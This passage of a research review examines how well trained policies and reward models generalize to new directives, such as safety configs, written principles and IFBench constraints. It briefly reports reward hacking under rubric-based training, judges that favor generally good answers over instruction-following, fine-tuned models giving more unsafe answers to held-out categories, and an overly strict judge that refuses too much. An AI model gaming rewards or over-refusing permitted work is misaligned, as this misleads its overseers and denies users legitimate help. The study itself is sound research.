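$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{trained score} - \text{untrained score, on held-out directives}}{\text{trained score} - \text{untrained score, on trained directives}}$$

With the simple prompted baseline, this ratio is $(0.293 - 0.091)/(0.408 - 0.182) = 0.202/0.226$, or about 89%. With the five-example baseline, it is $0.152/0.191$, or about 80%. The examples in that baseline came from pairs whose configs allowed the same categories as the test config. For held-out categories, the team had presumably kept these pairs out of fine-tuning, so the baseline had information that the fine-tuned model lacked. The 80% may therefore be a low estimate.

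The figure also depends on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Its score rose from 0.165 to 0.352 on trained categories and from 0.108 to 0.236 on held-out ones, so it retained 68% of the gain.

A high retained gain does not necessarily mean a better model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA produced a smaller improvement than full fine-tuning, but all of it was retained on held-out categories. The retained gain was slightly over 100%, yet the held-out scores were only 0.192 to 0.232, compared with 0.293 for full fine-tuning.

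Helpfulness and safety also generalized differently, which the overall score does not show. Full fine-tuning raised the share of helpful and safe responses almost as much on held-out categories (28.1 points) as on trained ones (28.3 points). The share of helpful but unsafe responses also rose, and it rose more on held-out categories (from 2.9% to 8.0%) than on trained ones (from 2.0% to 5.2%). Zhang and colleagues also report scores with every unsafe response replaced by a refusal, which separates the two effects. About two thirds of the shortfall in retained gain comes from unsafe responses, and the rest from less helpful safe ones.

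The extra unsafe responses may come from requests that mix allowed and forbidden content, which are more common in the held-out part of the test. For example, when a config allows only drugs, a request that mixes drugs with violence gives the model an opportunity to produce forbidden violence. The held-out categories themselves do not seem to be the cause, because the model was less likely to produce forbidden content from them than from the trained categories.

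The 89% held-out result has two limitations. First, it comes from only three directives. With 1,200 requests, the score for those three should be fairly precise, but three is a very small sample of the directives people might write. Second, the same kind of GPT-4o judge labeled risks in both the training data and the test. If it consistently overlooks some kind of harm, the model can learn to produce that harm and the test will count it as safe.

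### What preference optimization adds

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by DPO on the pairs. Each table cell gives the result for trained categories first and held-out categories second.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given the config | 0.182 / 0.091 | 23.7% / 14.7% | 2.0% / 2.9% |
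| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.238 / 0.189 | 47.5% / 40.4% | 17.2% / 15.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 0.408 / 0.293 | 52.0% / 42.8% | 5.2% / 8.0% |

On held-out categories, supervised fine-tuning added 0.098 to the score and DPO added 0.104. On trained categories, they added 0.056 and 0.170. DPO's gain on held-out categories was therefore 61% of its gain on trained categories, compared with 89% for the two stages combined.

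Supervised fine-tuning mostly made the model more willing to answer. It raised the share of responses that were both helpful and safe by over 20 points in both parts of the test, but it also made unsafe responses far more common. This willingness depends little on which categories a config names, which may be why it generalized to held-out categories. DPO mostly taught the model the limits on what it should answer. It removed 70% of the helpful but unsafe responses on trained categories and about half on held-out ones. To follow these limits, the model has to apply the particular config, so whether a category is new should matter more at this stage.

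These contributions depend on the order of the stages, since there was no run with DPO alone. Retained gain also becomes erratic when the improvement on trained directives is small. For supervised fine-tuning it would be 175%, mainly because the denominator, the gain on trained directives, is only 0.056.

The team could apply only the supervised stage to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because no public DPO service existed for those models at the time. Retained gains were 78% and 76%, measured against the same models given only the config. On held-out categories, helpful but unsafe responses rose from 1.8% to 16.5% for GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 11.1% for GPT-4o mini. The increase was larger for the larger model, so general ability evidently doesn't make up for a missing preference stage.

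### Configs written by people

The second test, CoSApien, has five configs written by safety specialists, with 40 requests each. These configs include kinds of rules that the templates don't. Every training config allowed or forbade whole categories, but a game studio's config makes exceptions within categories, allowing blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs, and insults aimed at a nationality but not at a religion. The config for a children's publisher for Arab and Islamic regions also has rules on subjects outside the eight categories, such as a rule that "going for a drink" must mean coffee or juice.

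The fine-tuned model handled some of the held-out directives well. When asked for the publisher's story about a character who opens a bar, it wrote about a woman who serves juice, coffee and tea. Overall it scored 0.597, while the comparison model, prompted with five handmade examples, scored 0.363. The table gives the share of unsafe responses by type of request.

| Request | Prompted comparison model | Fine-tuned model |
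|---|---|---|
| Entirely allowed | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Entirely forbidden | 52.4% | 15.9% |
| Partly allowed | 52.4% | 38.1% |

The fine-tuned model improved least on partly allowed requests, where it must write one part and leave out another. It gave unsafe responses to 8 of these 21 requests (38.1%), compared with 11 for the comparison model. The 95% confidence interval for the fine-tuned model runs from about 21% to 59%, and a single annotator judged every response. The exact rate is uncertain, but it is clearly too high for a company that relies on its config.

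The training pairs may explain part of this weakness. In one published example, the config allows financial crime and the request is about stealing. The rejected response gives instructions for identity theft, which also violates privacy, and the preferred response is a plain refusal. Under the error formula, a response that covered only the allowed part would have an error of 0.1, compared with 1 for the refusal. But the data can include such a response only if one of the generating models writes it. Pairs like this one teach the model to refuse mixed requests or answer them in full, and give no example of a partial answer.

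CoSApien is the stronger test of novelty, but a retained gain cannot be calculated from it because the comparison model started from a different version of Llama and there is no score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training. Its requests are milder than those in the other test, so the higher score of 0.597 does not mean that human-written rules are easier to follow.

### Earlier tests with styles and principles

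Two projects from 2024 tested new directives about style and values. On 921 unseen system messages, judges rated responses from Lee and colleagues' model, Janus, at least as good as those of Mistral 7B Instruct 75% of the time and at least as good as GPT-4's 66% of the time. These are strong results for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the version of Janus tested had only supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons with other models also don't measure how much of Janus's improvement on trained messages carried over to unseen ones, and the unseen messages are mostly new values of familiar factors.

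Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained models to follow written principles without preference labels. Their method, SAMI, has a model write responses under different sets of principles, then trains the model to make each response more probable under the principles it was written for than under the others, much like the contrastive term in the early work on hindsight relabeling. In a summarization experiment with principles such as "summaries should be scientific", the trained Llama 3 70B beat the original model up to 68% of the time on principles used in training and up to 67% on held-out ones.

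If 50% counts as no improvement, those win rates imply a retained gain of about 94%. This figure is rough because both win rates are best results, and a win rate does not measure the size of an improvement. Held-out principles about summaries are also new values of a familiar factor. The result is consistent with the 80% to 89% from the safety configs, and suggests that models keep most of the benefit of training when new directives are of a familiar kind.

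### New combinations and new requests

Zhang and colleagues could also have used the safety configs to test recombination by holding out some subsets of the trained categories, but they did not report such a test. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study combinations of safety rules more directly, though without written directives. For each of five categories (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex), they train a few vectors while keeping the rest of the model frozen. Placed before a request, these vectors make the model refuse if the request falls in that category. A developer can forbid several categories by placing their vectors one after another.

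The method cannot follow a directive about a new category, because that category has no vectors until someone trains them. It could in principle follow a new combination of trained categories, but Peng and colleagues' main test does not measure this. They divide the training examples evenly among all combinations of a given size, so the test pairs new requests with combinations already seen in training. With five vectors per category, Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 99.8% of forbidden requests, whether one category was active or four. It refused 1.8% to 4.3% of the requests it should have answered.

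In their baseline with written directives, the same model received a written summary of the forbidden categories and no training. It refused 76.7% of forbidden requests when one category was forbidden and 44.5% when four were. An untrained model may therefore understand each part of a directive and still follow the combination poorly. A held-out test of combined directives needs a baseline at each length, because a drop on longer directives could come from length alone.

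Giving a model new requests under a familiar directive is a different shift from giving it new directives. A model might keep to "no more than 50 words" in emails but exceed the limit in legal summaries because it has learned what legal writing usually looks like. A model can also follow a new directive only for the kinds of request it trained on. To tell these failures apart, experimenters would need to test trained and held-out directives on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. CoSApien changes the directives and the requests together, so its results mix the two shifts.

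Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, studied which preference pairs to use when directives combine many constraints. They generated 48,000 prompts from 23 constraints that code can check. These constraints form only 253 pairs, so even with two constraints per prompt, each pair could appear about 190 times. A dataset this size can easily achieve the pairwise coverage that helped robots recombine instructions. But it contains only 23 kinds of constraint, so success on a new combination would be little evidence that a model can follow a 24th kind.

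Pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, but a mixture often worked best. This makes sense if the model learns from clear contrasts that constraints matter and from close contrasts to check each one. Giving both responses the same opening helped slightly but consistently. Prompts of moderate difficulty led to better generalization across tasks than easier or harder ones. Kim and colleagues measure generalization across tasks here, which may not match generalization to held-out constraints.

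### Directives about something training never varied

Wanaskar and colleagues tested a wider range of directives than the safety studies. Their method, CITA, continues training a DPO-trained model with the DPO loss plus an explicit penalty for drifting from that model. Their benchmark, ECLIPTICA, has ten directives, such as being concise, empathetic or creative. The score is the product of how well responses fit their directives and how much they change from one directive to another. CITA scored 0.367, compared with 0.389 for ordinary DPO.

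It is unclear whether these ten directives were new to the models. According to the paper's FAQ, training covers ten instruction types, but an appendix describes a single training template, which names the harms a request may involve and asks for a safe and helpful response. The safe response is always preferred. If the appendix is correct, all ten directives were held out, several involved wholly new factors, and the training data contained no label flips.

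The benchmark cannot show how much training contributed in either case. Wanaskar and colleagues subtract the scores of models that were trained without directives and also receive none during the test. The difference therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of adding the directive to the input, which accounted for most of the improvement in the work of Pitis and colleagues. Wanaskar and colleagues do list a score of 0.12 for prompting alone, but the models that received no directive scored between 0.204 and 0.244, so the 0.12 probably comes from a different setup and is not a usable baseline.

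The paper also gives approximate success rates for directives outside the ten trained types.

| Kind of novelty | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "formal" for "professional" | about 90% |
| Recombination | "concise" and "professional" together | about 75% |
| Similar new type | "academic", close to "educational" | about 60% |
| Wholly new type | "Socratic questioning" | about 30% |

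The other evidence would predict this order. However, the figures are weak evidence for any particular rate, because they come without the number of directives tested, the way success was judged, or the success rates before training. In one failed combination that the paper reports, the model was told to be empathetic and concise about criticism at work, and it only thanked the user for the feedback.

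Two other tests used directives with clearer goals. One compared "Refuse any potentially harmful request" with "Only refuse clearly dangerous requests". The refusal rate differed by 40 percentage points for CITA and 49 for DPO. The other compared "At most 50 words" with "At least 200 words with examples". If the models had followed both directives, answers under the second would have been at least four times as long, but they were only 1.14 times as long with CITA and 1.12 times with DPO.

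Wanaskar and colleagues point out that their training data has no preference pairs about length. It does have pairs that contrast safe and unsafe responses, so the models had practice with the difference that the refusal directives control. This suggests that a new directive works better when it concerns something that varied between the training responses. The comparison isn't conclusive, because refusing is a simpler change than planning a response of a given length. The models also started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks the Instruct version's general instruction training. A model with that training might already be able to follow a word limit, and preference training on safety would then only have to preserve that ability.

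## Reward models tested on principles they were not trained on

A reward model that takes directives as input could make it much easier to train a policy on new ones. A developer would write the directive, the policy would generate responses to some requests, and the reward model would score them, so nobody would need to collect new preferences. But the reward model would not have been trained on that directive, and the policy would learn from any errors in the reward model's scores.

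Training can also magnify those mistakes, because the policy moves toward whatever scores highest. Two studies of *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good response, illustrate this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90% of the scoring weight went to criteria for including something. After training, responses met more of these criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for leaving something out (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The uneven weights may not have caused this difference, because the evidence is only a correlation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model covered more of the required points after rubric training, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

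### Following instructions or recognizing good answers

An ordinary preference dataset fits at least two rules: "prefer the response that follows the instruction" and "prefer the response that looks like a good answer". To find out which rule a reward model learns, Clymer, Baker and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B to judge responses to one kind of instruction and tested it on another (*Generalization Analogies*, or GENIES, 2023). They did this for 69 pairings of training and test data.

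Many results looked excellent. After training on Python problems, the model chose the right response to 84% of questions about US history. But it often chose wrongly on some pairings designed so that the two rules would favor different responses. When the instruction was to answer inaccurately, it still favored accurate answers. It also preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt mentioned a reward for disobeying, such as $100 for answering in capitals after an instruction not to.

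Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a rule that needs no preference training, which is to choose the response that is more predictable to the pretrained model. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, but with the correct label on only 66%. It may not have been relying on predictability itself, because models did not rely on predictability much more when it had matched the labels well in their training data. Another possibility is that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful persona, are easier to learn from a small dataset.

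Goal misgeneralization is a likelier explanation for most of these failures than lack of ability. When Clymer and colleagues trained the model on a few hundred examples of the test task itself, its accuracy was close to perfect on most tasks, although the extra examples may also have taught it new skills. Their training pairs contrasted clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, so a model could usually pick the better response without paying close attention to the instruction. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models did no better on average when the two rules disagreed.

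### Training a judge on written principles

One remedy is to train the reward model on many explicit principles. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compiled 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and reserved 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

For the benchmark, ten language models answered each request while trying to follow a principle. Four strong models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking in which the order of every pair of answers had support from enough of the four (for example, three). Two people checked each ranking, and the benchmark includes only those that both accepted.

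The two annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because the annotators accepted most rankings. They also saw the proposed ranking before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The labels are reasonable but less certain than the 89% agreement suggests. The training labels came from a similar process without the human check.

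The reward model starts from Qwen3-8B. It takes in a principle, a request and several responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses. GRPO rewards each evaluation mainly for accuracy, and the penalty for reversing two responses grows with the difference in their quality. If the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly on RABench.

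| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary reward model) | 63.0% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B (ordinary reward model) | 64.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (ordinary reward model) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| Same, supervised training instead of GRPO | 62.3% |
| Same, without principles in training or testing | 67.4% |

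RewardAnything beats the ordinary reward models by 10 to 19 points and nearly matches GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were two of the four models that labeled both the training and test data, so their high scores and RewardAnything's may partly reflect agreement with those four models.

The model in the last row never received a principle, yet it ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly. More than half of RewardAnything's 31.9-point lead over guessing could therefore be achieved without reading the principle.

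Supervised training on the same data left the model 9 points worse than before training. Yu and colleagues think it memorized the training principles. This is plausible, but they report no scores on those principles, so one can't check the explanation or calculate a retained gain for either method.

The 50 reserved principles also come from the same five categories as the other 150, so most are probably new values of familiar factors, like the unseen style messages in the earlier tests of policies. A harder test would exclude every principle about tone from training and then test on tone.

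Yu and colleagues tested one principle from outside their collection. Under this principle, a model should refuse harmful requests, rarely refuse safe ones, and word any necessary refusal gently while offering alternatives. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 requests with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than either the original model or one trained with Skywork's reward model, and more of its refusals offered alternatives. This is how such a reward model is meant to be used, but the evidence covers only one new principle.

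### A benchmark that barely needs its principles

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from people's written comments on responses. For example, a comment that some code lacks explanations becomes the principle "includes inline comments" with the answer "no". After they kept only principles on which annotators broadly agreed, 1,414 distinct ones remained. Their faster reward model predicts whether a response satisfies the principle, and its score is

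$$r(s,x,y) = \log P(\text{Yes}\mid s,x,y) - \log P(\text{No}\mid s,x,y)$$

PrincipleBench is a set of 487 response pairs in which one response satisfies a principle and the other does not. Three annotators had to agree on every label, so these labels are more reliable than RABench's. The model scored 91.6%, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on the same requests and responses and given no principle, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs.

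PrincipleBench has the same weakness as Preference Bench, because a response that is better overall also tends to be better on clarity, accuracy, relevance and the other qualities in the test. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were also the most common themes in the training principles, so the benchmark mostly tests familiar principles on new responses.

RewardAnything scored only 73.5% there, but its sensitivity to response order, rather than a failure to generalize, probably explains some of the low score. The scoring is stricter for judges that compare responses side by side, because they must choose correctly in both orders, so random choices would score 25% instead of 50%. On another benchmark, RewardAnything scored 77.1% when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

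Another experiment gives better evidence that the principle affects the score. Wang and colleagues normally chose a principle to suit each part of JudgeBench, a benchmark about correctness. When they used "accuracy of information" for every part, the score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%.

A policy trained with a slower version of this reward model improved on general benchmarks. But the policy never received the principles that determined its rewards, so it could not learn to follow them on request.

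### Removing varied safety rules from training

The most informative ablation comes from *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026). The paper's Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) scores how safe the last response in a conversation is under a given safety config.

For each existing conversation, a language model invents one category that the response violates and another that it doesn't. The algorithm then varies the config by randomly dropping old categories and may insert the new ones. The label is "unsafe" if the resulting config contains any category that the response violates, and "safe" otherwise. For instance, a cocktail recipe could become unsafe when a rule against alcohol is added to the config. Labels can therefore change without new human annotation.

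A second technique is to write stricter and looser versions of the same category and train the model to distinguish them. Language models sometimes ignore the requested change in strictness, so the team tests each pair on real conversations and keeps it only if they are statistically confident that the stricter version catches more than 95% of what the looser one catches.

The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of unsafe responses a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix use configs seen in training. CoSApien (the human-written configs from the policy tests) and DynaBench were not in the training data.

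| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 0.762 | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| CSRM without varied configs | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| CSRM, full training | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.758 |

Without varied configs, training greatly improved the BeaverTails score, but did not improve the CoSApien score and worsened the DynaBench score. Adding varied configs raised the scores on the unseen configs by 0.131 and 0.066 but barely changed the scores on the familiar tests, as in the robot experiments on coverage.

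The ablation also removed about 260,000 examples, so the smaller amount of data could explain the result. But in that case, scores on the familiar tests should have fallen too. A greater limitation is that the trained model scored only 0.024 higher than the untrained model on DynaBench. DynaBench's rules are often long and require more complicated reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues had to select the 20 most relevant rules for each conversation to fit them into the input. Varied training seems to help much more with new categories of content than with rules that are hard to apply.

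CSRM also retains safety norms that its config does not contain. Jiang and colleagues took responses that violate a single category and changed only the rule about that category. With the rule in place, the model marked 84% of them unsafe. When they deleted the rule, it still marked about 72% unsafe, although its training labels treat such responses as safe. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, the figure dropped to about 14%. So developers should state explicitly what they allow, since omitting a rule may have little effect.

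Explicit permission is less reliable when the config contradicts itself. When one clause forbade a category and another allowed it, CSRM usually favored the permission, but the results varied greatly by topic. It marked 32% of violent responses unsafe, compared with 83% of responses about financial crime.

A judge's errors carry over to the policies trained with it. Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B separately for each CoSApien config, with one of three judges supplying the safety reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used as a judge without further training, marks too many responses unsafe. Under the config for language learning, the policy trained with this judge through reinforcement learning scored 0.931 for safety and 3.04 for helpfulness, while the policy trained with CSRM scored 0.825 and 4.71. Policies trained with CSRM had the best combined score in all ten comparisons, but under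 reinforcement learning they were always less safe than those trained with Llama. Developers for whom any violation would do serious harm might reasonably prefer the stricter judge.

### Long profiles and self-written principles

A judge may understand every part of an instruction but fail to identify the relevant part. The judges in EVALUESTEER did far worse with a full user profile than with only the relevant statements. Ghate and colleagues built 288 profiles by combining answers to the World Values Survey with preferences about length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They tested four general language models and two dedicated reward models, without training any of them on these profiles.

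The full profile raised the best judge's accuracy from 42% to about 75%. To find out which parts of it the judges followed, Ghate and colleagues had them choose between a response that matched only the user's values and one that matched only the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six judges favored style, by an average of 33 points. They still favored style when the researchers used four statements of each kind, instead of the full profile's roughly 200 about values and four about style. This suggests that the preference wasn't just a result of the values being harder to find in the full profile.

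Such a profile doesn't make style the wrong choice, and the user might well care more about style than values. The benchmark still counts the response with the right values as correct, which lowers the scores somewhat. The uniform preference for style is still a concern, because a policy trained by these judges could adopt a user's favorite tone while contradicting their beliefs. Without a profile, the judges tended to favor secular answers, and most favored longer ones.

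Some reward models write their own principles for each request before judging. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, ran a preliminary experiment on whether this helps. They compared judging without principles, with self-written principles, and with filtered principles, which they kept only if the resulting scores matched the correct labels. The table gives accuracy on difficult chat comparisons and on comparisons of how well responses satisfy checkable constraints.

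| Judge | Principles | Difficult chat | Checkable constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-written | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped only Gemma, and only on chat. Filtered principles helped in every case, but the filter uses the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for new requests. Even with this advantage, accuracy on checkable constraints rose by less than 2 points. Much of the difficulty with these constraints is probably in applying a principle correctly, which a better principle can't fix.

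Liu and colleagues then trained their DeepSeek-GRM models with reinforcement learning to write better principles. A later method, *C2* (2026), trains on helpful and misleading rubrics. Its 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 78.5% on four preference benchmarks, matching a judge that received rubrics from a model four times its size. Both methods train models to predict a general preference, so their results don't measure how well a model follows a principle chosen by a user.

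### Whether later judges still reward the wrong feature

Later judges still have the weakness that GENIES found, though the strongest general models seem much less affected than dedicated reward models. The broadest evidence comes from *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 judges on 842 instructions, including system prompts. All the responses to an instruction came from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, so a judge gains little from recognizing a generally good answer.

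Wen and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to measure how closely each judge's ranking matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Humans scored 0.755, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609. No dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2. If one ignores ties, these scores mean that humans ranked about 88% of pairs correctly, Gemini 3 Pro about 80%, and the dedicated reward models at most 60%.

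Dedicated reward models scored low, as expected if they had learned to recognize good answers instead of answers that follow instructions. But some of their errors, such as miscounting words, may reflect a lack of ability. General ability clearly matters, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.089 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.238. Even the best judges were worse at noticing violations than at confirming that a response had met a constraint.

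Reversing the criteria separates the two explanations better, because a judge that only recognizes good answers will keep its old verdict. Pitis and colleagues (2024) found this tendency when they told reward models to favor poor responses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed medical criteria while keeping the conversation and response the same. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another.

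However, their judge was the small, older Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Even when they kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that violated it, the judge changed its verdict only 37.7% of the time. It was therefore a poor judge in general, so the experiment is weak evidence that new criteria pose a special problem.

Stronger judges can also struggle when a familiar scale is reversed. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) numbered rubric levels in reverse order, then converted the scores back. A judge that relied only on the written descriptions should have given the same scores, apart from random variation. All the judges, including proprietary ones, were affected to some degree.

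*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It tested the effect of editing one rubric criterion to favor a particular response, using 398 pairs. The edit raised the log-odds of choosing that response by an average of 4.58, enough to turn odds of 10 to 1 against it into nearly 10 to 1 in its favor. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect, so this judge was responding to the criterion's meaning.

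## Released models given unfamiliar constraints

In most of the studies so far, the researchers trained the models they tested, so they knew which directives were new. But the models were usually small and their training data narrow. Tests of released models show what realistic training achieves at full scale. However, companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure that a directive is new to a model. They also usually lack a score from before preference training, so they can't calculate a retained gain.

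A model can break a directive for at least three reasons. Suppose the directive is "end every paragraph with a question" and a paragraph ends with a statement. The model may have missed the directive, which is most likely in a long prompt. It may have interpreted the directive correctly but been unable to carry it out, which is a capability failure. Or a behavior learned in training, such as closing with a summary, may have overridden the directive, which is closer to goal misgeneralization.

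### New constraints in IFBench

IFEval has only 25 constraint templates, so developers can easily train on all of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench, the test on which hindsight relabeling beat partial credit. It was designed to check whether models that score high on IFEval can also follow other constraints. Its constraints involve skills such as counting, copying parts of the prompt and arranging words. For example, one requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions.

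In 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The IFBench paper attributes this gap to overfitting, but the team also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the gap reflects both novelty and difficulty. IFBench prompts contain at most two constraints, so the models probably didn't overlook them, but we can't tell from the scores whether the models lacked the ability to follow them or failed out of habit.

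The training experiments are more informative because the training constraints are known. The team used GRPO to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the IFEval constraints and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. The table gives the percentage of constraints or prompts satisfied.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (trained constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (held-out constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
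| IFBench, counting only | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format only | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, words only | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences only | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The retained gain would be 172%, but only because IFEval left little room for improvement. Training removed 59% of the failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench, so a good deal of the improvement carried over, but far from all of it. The 29 extra constraints were also meant to teach basic skills such as copying and counting, so many IFBench constraints probably require the model to use skills it practiced in new ways.

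Combining constraints in training prompts helped, and training with up to five or six per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though the test prompts have fewer. Adding IFEval constraints to the other 29 training constraints affected IFBench scores much less than IFEval scores.

Models also scored consistently lower when trained on a range of values separate from the test range, such as training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. Even a new value of a familiar factor can therefore lower scores somewhat. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

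IFEval scores fell the most when training left out the whole category of length or keyword constraints, and barely changed when it left out letter case or format. Training on format constraints could add little, because the model already satisfied 94% of them beforehand. But starting ability doesn't fully explain the differences, since the model began at similar levels on letter case (83%) and keywords (79%).

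The experiment most relevant to preference training compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts. Each DPO pair contained one response that satisfied every constraint and another that broke at least one. GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 points on IFBench, depending on the starting model, so most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar constraints.

### Scores in late 2026

The gap has narrowed but not closed. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on both tests for open models with 106 to 122 billion parameters.

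| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 91.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.4% | 76.1% |
| Rufus-Air | 95.4% | 76.9% |

GLM-4.5-Air and Rufus-Air start from the same pretrained model, so the 43-point difference between them on IFBench comes from later training. One stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following raised the score from 63.8% to 77.8%. The finished Rufus-Air still fails 23% of IFBench prompts, compared with 5% of IFEval prompts.

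In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard. Another version of Grok and MiniMax-M3 came next. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had therefore either scored lower or not been tested.

These scores are weaker evidence about new directives than the 2025 scores. IFBench and its 29 companion training constraints have been public since July 2025. Chang and colleagues removed 130 examples that overlapped with IFBench from the public datasets they used. Their filter detects shared wording, so it could miss a differently worded prompt with the same constraint. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because harder constraints would produce a gap even in a model that generalizes perfectly.

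### Small changes to a directive

A model can also fail when a familiar directive changes slightly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ten similar versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. They reworded the prompt, added a harmless constraint, or changed the task or a value, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes only if it succeeds on all ten versions.

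GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval and about 78% on the stricter test, a relative drop of 18.3%. This was the smallest drop among 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

Much of each drop could come from requiring a model to pass all ten versions. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual result is better than that, so the drop doesn't show that the changed prompts were harder. A fairer baseline would be ten attempts at the original prompt.

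A smaller experiment gives better evidence of inconsistency. Dong and colleagues varied the word limits in 48 prompts in steps of ten and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many of them. Any response that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the model must have been able to write a valid response. It is also unlikely to have overlooked the limit in such short prompts. The model seems to interpret the limit correctly but follow it unreliably. Sampling several responses and selecting among them was the most effective remedy the team tried, which fits this explanation.

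### Rules defined only in a long context

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied directives that are much more likely to be new. It used CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that experts wrote around knowledge absent from pretraining. In one example, the user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events, and a 40,000-token document defines the rules. If an event number is missing, the log must contain the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning", so a response that spots the missing number but omits the label is wrong.

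GPT-5.1 met 76% of individual requirements but passed only 22.55% of tasks, because tasks average about 17 requirements and the model must meet all of them to pass. In 75% of the tasks where it missed exactly one requirement, that requirement was a local rule, such as one about format, order or labels. Only 23% of these rules could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the context.

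Yet when the researchers asked the model to list the rules, its lists covered 94.4% of the local rules used in grading. Adding the list to the prompt raised the pass rate to 26.09%, and having the model check and repair its draft raised it to 28.14%. The improvement depended on the rules themselves, since rules from the wrong task lowered the pass rate below the original figure and a general critique with the same computation brought no gain.

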